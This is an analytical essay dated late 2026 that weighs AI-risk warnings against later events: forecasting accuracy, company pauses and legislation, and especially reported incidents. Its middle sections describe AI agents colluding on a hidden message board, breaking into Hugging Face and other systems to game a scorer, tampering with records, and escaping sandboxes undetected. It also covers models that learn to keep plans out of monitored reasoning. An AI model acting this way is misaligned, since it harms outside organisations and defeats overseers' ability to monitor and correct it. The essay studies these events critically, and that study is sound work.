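### How fast AI has improved

In September 2024, William Saunders said AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. In December 2026, AI still could not do most of the jobs people do.

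In mathematics, AI had already gone much further than experts expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

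Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September.

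Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. "Almost everyone" is also too strong for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different group of forecasters, whose median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. They were also fairly close on most other tests. They missed badly only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

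These results are a good reason to take insiders seriously about how fast AI will improve. They support the rest of the warnings much less, because someone can predict the speed correctly and still be wrong about the danger. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Systems that could do most jobs would probably have had such effects, though companies can be slow to adopt new technology.

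Daniel Kokotajlo made the most detailed forecasts of any former insider. In April 2025, he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that by the end of 2025 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on a standard software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction. In July they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

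They graded their own predictions, and the result depends partly on how they combined them. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. They deserve credit for publishing testable forecasts and reporting that some failed.

Kokotajlo's expected dates have moved a lot since then. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considered when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group made a bigger change in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that in 2027 a company would probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had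 given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The main reason was an estimate by METR, the AI evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues had thought such a large effect from AI very unlikely so soon. Even their most aggressive forecast in August gave it less than a 4% chance by November. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

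A forecast that moves by more than a year within three months is a poor guide to the exact date. But this one moved because even some of the people most worried about fast progress had underestimated its speed. Their forecast for 2027 will be much easier to judge in a year.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Saunders also warned that advanced AI might carry out cyberattacks on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did so during a test of their hacking ability.

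The most active model was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company ran many copies of its models as agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions. They turned a shared internal system into a message board, where they divided up work and shared what they found.

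Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the scorer, so the attack didn't help them.

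OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

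The events unfolded over more than two months:

- 12 May: During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents.
- Late May: An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- 5 July: After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an incident. They rebuild the affected system, and testing resumes.
- 8 July: Agents set up a new message board.
- 11 July: Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.
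- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion.
- 19 July: An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads the company to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's security staff took nine days to discover that the company's own models had broken into Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. They had also missed an earlier chance. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May.

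The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also took over part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. Afterwards they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator access. OpenAI said none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

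The incident supports two of the charges against the companies. The first is that nobody can reliably control these systems. OpenAI found that attempts at this kind of cheating had become more common during training, and that training had then reinforced them. This is the weakness in training that Saunders described in 2024.

The other charge is that managers neglect safety. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July may have been worse, but OpenAI could have turned them on without first solving alignment.

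Nathan Lambert took a calmer view in Interconnects. He thought the agents were trying to do the task OpenAI had given them, using skills nobody knew they had, and were far from independent entities. Developers train models to cooperate, keep notes and persist, so it is not very surprising that these agents did all three.

Lambert is right that the agents showed no sign of wanting to escape from people for its own sake. But it is hard to say that they were all doing what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others.

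The incident is weaker evidence about the products people use, because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and mostly studied one week in July. OpenAI did not pay them but could redact their report, and they said the report disclosed any important redactions. They did not check OpenAI's own account, so outsiders have only the company's word for what its staff saw in May and how well its monitors would have worked.

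### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic and Meta later made admissions similar to OpenAI's about their own systems, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

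That case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which supports Lambert's view that companies were not watching their models closely enough. The wider search is more reassuring because it suggests that such incidents are rare. But most of those records probably came from models without internet access, so the rate among models that could have reached outside systems would be higher than four in 481 million.

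In all four cases, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents recognised that they were attacking a real company.

A fifth incident, in July 2026, is harder to excuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge and had deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

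AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models.

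These experiments weaken the defence that a model was only confused. If a model tends to conclude that a situation is fake whenever that would let it continue, believing it is in a test is not a good excuse. The researchers recommended treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Some of Claude's other unintended actions were less dangerous but still involved the outside world. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and had submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website.

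### Whether people can still monitor the models

OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have caught the July attack in time depends on the models writing down what they are thinking. Today's models often have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so a monitor can look for bad plans in what they write. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. Joe Benton, who later resigned from Anthropic, and Mark Chen of OpenAI were co-authors.

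The method could fail in at least two ways. A model might become able to solve hard problems without writing anything down, or it might learn to leave the incriminating parts out of what it writes.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported good news about the second problem. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that current models were bad at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI was more worried by November, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that better base models and some design changes improve reasoning without written steps. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI called both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but concluded that more capable models will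 be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper and had already written in September that this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable.

AISI reached a similar conclusion on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 described several of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only six-minute problems, approximately. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to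 keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, the researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs.

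The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape. Counting those runs, it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. The version AISI tested also lacked some of the released model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

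Models are also increasingly likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that the model was putting on an act 96% of the time, since it may have considered the possibility without believing it. But if a model almost always suspects a test, researchers have few examples of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

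Anthropic's own measurements support this. Researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether suspicion of a test had influenced a real choice. They found that it had in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts they examined, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complained that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. These figures weaken one of Jan Leike's reasons for optimism. In January he argued that Opus 4.5 recognised tests less often and still behaved better, but test recognition seems to be rising in the newer models.

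### Evidence against the warnings

The best evidence that companies can fix such problems comes from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

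Anthropic's result is compatible with AISI's finding that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at escaping unnoticed, because the two tests measured different things. AISI asked the model to escape, which tested its ability. Anthropic measured how often the model crossed the boundary while doing something else, which has more to do with its inclinations. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 was, but better at it than earlier models when it tries. Mills described this combination in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), writing that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

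The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large and supports Leike's claim that developers can train specific bad behaviour out of a model. It is weaker evidence that they can do the same for behaviour nobody has thought to test for. Suspicion of being tested also makes it harder to know how far the improvement carries over to real use. A rate of 3.1% could still mean a lot of violations at a company running very large numbers of agents, although better sandboxes would stop many of them.

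Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, updating an argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In that report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that hidden and severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it was wrong about that.

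This is more useful than a general assurance, because outsiders can check each part against new evidence. The report also lists ways it might be mistaken. Models might be better at acting covertly, or more aware of tests, than Anthropic believed, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. AISI's December results make the first two worries more serious. A low rating could still be right, since a model that can evade a monitor may not be inclined to do anything terrible. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the rating covers current models, whereas Evan Hubinger and most of the other critics worried about later ones.

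The most obvious evidence against the warnings, that no AI catastrophe has happened, is weak. Someone who in mid-2024 put the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years at 10%, spread evenly over time, would have expected only about a 2.6% chance of one by the end of 2026. Someone who thought a catastrophe impossible would have expected none, so two and a half years without one barely help to decide between the two views. They would be strong evidence against anyone who had said that the models of 2024 or 2025 were likely to cause a catastrophe, but none of the main critics said that. Jacob Coxon said that today's AI was not yet a threat to civilisation.

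Smaller incidents are more informative because there are enough of them to show a pattern. So far, in tests, models have done things that their developers did not want and did not notice for weeks or months, but the damage has been small, and at least one kind of violation has become much rarer.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to measure how well companies are preparing, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for existential safety, lower than their overall grades. This fits the critics' view that the companies handle today's risks better than the ones they expect from superintelligence.

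The index relies partly on what companies disclose, so a company that kept a good plan secret would score badly, while one that published a good plan but ignored it might score well. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral grader, and its grades predate the Hugging Face attack and any improvements since. The D+ is better evidence that neither company has published an adequate plan than that neither has one, although staff at both have said that alignment is unsolved.

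### The warnings one by one

A warning that something could happen is easier to confirm than to refute, because one example confirms it. Forecasts with dates are a fairer test of whether the people giving the warnings were right.

| Warning | Who gave it | By December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI could plausibly arrive by September 2027 | Saunders, 2024 | Still untested | AI cannot yet do most jobs, but about nine months remain |
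| Advanced AI could carry out cyberattacks on its own | Saunders, 2024 | Borne out | OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, with limited damage |
| OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities | Saunders, 2024 | Borne out | It did not grasp what its agents could do until weeks after a team saw early signs |
| AI might hide its misbehaviour until after release | Saunders, 2024 | Still untested | Agents tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, but only during a test |
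| OpenAI will not be ready for AGI in time | Saunders, 2024 | Still untested | AGI has not arrived, though the July incident is a bad sign |
| AI would improve in 2025 as fast as *AI 2027* predicted | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Not borne out | Measurable progress was at about 65–75% of the predicted pace |
| AI will take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Still untested | Their latest forecast still makes this possible |
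| Monitoring models through their reasoning may be fragile | Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | Borne out | OpenAI and AISI both found it weakening, though it still works fairly well |
| Pressure to race will make Anthropic cut corners | Coxon, 2026 | Still untested | The prediction is only three months old |
| There is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Hubinger, 2026 | Still untested | Even if everyone survives the decade, that would not prove the estimate wrong |

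## What the companies changed in response

OpenAI and Anthropic changed more in the second half of 2026 than in the previous two years. Both slowed some of their training, and OpenAI monitors its models much more widely than it did in July. Outsiders can usually find out what a company promised and often what it did, but hardly anyone has measured how much difference the changes made.

It is also hard to tell whether the warnings or something else prompted the changes, because the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the Hugging Face attack, a sudden jump in what the models could do and the autumn resignations all came within about four months.

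### OpenAI's safety committee and framework

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after Jan Leike resigned, and in September gave it the authority to delay a release. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the nonprofit that oversees the business and could halt the release of a model. These commitments carry some legal weight, because a state could object if OpenAI ignored them.

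Outsiders still don't know whether the committee has ever used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say when the Associated Press asked in November 2025, because its proceedings are confidential. A power over releases is also poorly suited to what went wrong in July 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release the model most active in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers development as well as release. In April 2025 the company loosened it in one respect, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment.

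On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking ability. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the "critical" threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

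### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI had begun to slow down before it reached that conclusion. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

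The pause was fairly narrow. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, less than four weeks after the company first said the model might be critical. OpenAI may well have finished the necessary safeguards in that time, but only OpenAI judged whether it had.

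The change to monitoring will probably matter more than the two weeks. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Under the new system, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

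If the system detects an attack and works as designed, staff would halt the attack about an hour later. In July, they took nine days to discover that their own models were responsible. The detectors that monitor models' internal activity should help if models learn to keep bad plans out of their written reasoning, but OpenAI's statement gives no figure for how many attacks the whole system would miss.

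OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is separate from the 20% it pledged to superintelligence alignment in 2023. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The company also rebuilt its training environments to work offline, then had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI is much better off finding these holes itself than learning of them from another company. The findings also show how hard it is to contain such models with barriers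 alone, however well built.

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The pause covered training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The agents had done this over the summer, so the second pause does not show that the August safeguards had failed. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. By late October it was writing about resuming frontier training, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

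OpenAI has started to replace confidence, a vague standard, with a firmer one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the second pause, the company wrote that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. There is also still no independent check if a company writes and approves its own safety case.

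None of the accounts of these pauses credits them to warnings from staff. OpenAI named two causes, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It did describe what it was doing as "pacing", a word from the employees' letter three weeks earlier. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist who explained the pause to reporters, had signed that letter, so the same worry could have led him both to sign and to slow down.

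### The pledge Anthropic removed

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop development whenever a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control the risks. According to an unsigned summary, *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the company now has to pause only if its leaders decide both that Anthropic is leading the AI race and that the danger has become "material".

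Anthropic's stated reason was that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". This is the argument about rivals again, and it has some force, because a company well behind the leaders would achieve little by stopping. A promise that managers would break under pressure is also less useful than a weaker one they would keep.

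However, the new rule, unlike the old promise, depends on each company's opinion of who is ahead, which is a weakness if other companies adopt it. If three companies had models of about the same quality, and each thought one of the others was slightly ahead, all three could agree that the danger was material and none would have to pause.

The removal is some of the best evidence for the charge that competition prevents companies from preparing. Anthropic had the highest grade of any company in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer, yet it gave up its firmest commitment, citing what other developers might do. The critics had wanted the opposite. Anthropic could still choose to pause, though, and nine months later it delayed a training run that no public rule required it to delay.

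### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had disclosed three cases of Claude breaking into other organisations' systems less than three weeks earlier. In September its position changed. Dario Amodei proposed three steps in "We Must Pace the Frontier":

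1. Companies should let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of an employee.
2. Democratic governments and the industry should together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States should seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed only to the first, the only one it could carry out alone. Amodei wrote in his second essay that the company had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. He also announced three measures to slow the company down.

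Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause should make it harder for outsiders to use new models to hack or build weapons. Anthropic's staff can still use these models, so the pause does little about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It also widens the gap between what insiders and the public can see.

The second is a delay in pretraining the next model, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He considered six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more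 than a few months apart.

Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the pretraining delay slowed Anthropic down. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, someone on the staff would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may prove more useful than the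 delay. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its original training schedule.

Amodei said the company acted to hold itself to a higher standard and did not say that any employee's warning had changed his mind. His first essay came out four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, but the reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

### How much time the measures buy

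Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated how far each measure would postpone dangerous AI. Its forecasting model works in roughly this way:

1. The forecasters measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.
2. They estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that could replace a company's software engineers.
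3. They let AI speed up research as it improves, so that each advance brings the next one closer.
4. They add a policy, such as a waiting period, and compare when various milestones arrive with and without it. They repeat this under many different assumptions and report the median.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's preferred method for the second step, which starts from how much AI already speeds up engineers. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI last year and twice as fast this year, the gain has doubled from 0.5 to 1. The forecasters estimate how long each doubling takes and extend the trend until AI would be worth more to the company than its engineers.

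Lifland reported that, on this model, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can still run experiments, find better training methods and improve the models they have. A run that begins in January should start from better methods than one that began in November, which should make up most of the lost time.

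The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it would apply to every important new model. Each model would start helping with research two weeks later, which would delay its successor, and the delays would add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

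| Measure | Median estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
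| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, even the 60-day wait he proposes as a legal minimum would gain about a third of a year, or roughly two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months. The gain is no larger because staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

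All these numbers come from a single model, and its builders moved their forecast by more than a year between August and November. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low and describes the estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain. But the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the dates, because it depends mostly on whether research continues during a delay.

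The estimate is consistent with Amodei's remark that six weeks is very substantial. Amodei was talking about the race, in which a six-week delay could lose Anthropic the lead, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Neither was assessing how much safer the next model will be, which was the reason Amodei gave for the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it will be readier in Miles Brundage's sense even if AGI arrives no later. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the company improved.

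Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, since this would slow the research. Pachocki has proposed a limit based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would be good but less effective than other ways of pacing. A developer could cheat by building a very capable model that predicted some text badly on purpose. The three still thought a perplexity limit would be harder to cheat than a rule requiring companies to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a number.

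### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has made fewer public changes. It published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI. Such a document takes months to write, so his explanation can't have prompted it. In September 2025 DeepMind extended the framework to cover models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

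DeepMind does not appear to have announced a training pause or a waiting period like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though it may have made changes without announcing them. Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay, and many of the company's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", but neither commits DeepMind to anything. DeepMind has lost ground to both rivals, and a company that is behind has less reason to think its own pause would help.

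### Pressure from governments

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to act together immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that all the frontier labs would negotiate and third parties could verify. The legislators did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

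Verification is the most important part of this request because it would deal with each company's fear that the others would cheat. The companies do not seem to have agreed on such a framework. Pachocki was still proposing common limits in November, and Amodei's measures bind only Anthropic.

CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The commission can demand records that no journalist or outside auditor could get. But it is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which is better suited to pursuing a company that misleads customers about its safety than one that admits it is not ready.

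Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, which Transformer compared. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
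- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the critics want, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. Even if it became law immediately, they would begin in mid-2028, after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers. President Trump has also said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

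### Whether the companies lobby against the rules they ask for

Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, had already accused the companies of lobbying against rules they publicly support, citing OpenAI's opposition to mandatory outside audits.

OpenAI has since replied in general terms in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which says the company is committed to "supporting broad calls for action" and wants governments to act urgently. OpenAI supports pre-release testing by public institutions, independent assessments and "harmonized frameworks" for transparency, and it promised proposals for pacing "soon".

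A company can sincerely want national rules and still oppose a badly written state bill. Following different rules in every state would be expensive and might not make anyone safer. But "harmonized" rules could mean raising every state to the strictest standard or lowering the strictest states' standards, and the second would be much cheaper for the companies. Supporting independent assessments is also a much weaker commitment than accepting a law that requires them.

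In 2025, Amodei opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace theirs. He now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply with it should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both positions, although he thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its interests.

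Anthropic, to its credit, supported California's SB 53, but it has also reportedly lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections. The three federal proposals contain much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have said they want, so it will be fairly clear whether the companies' lobbyists are working to pass or weaken them.
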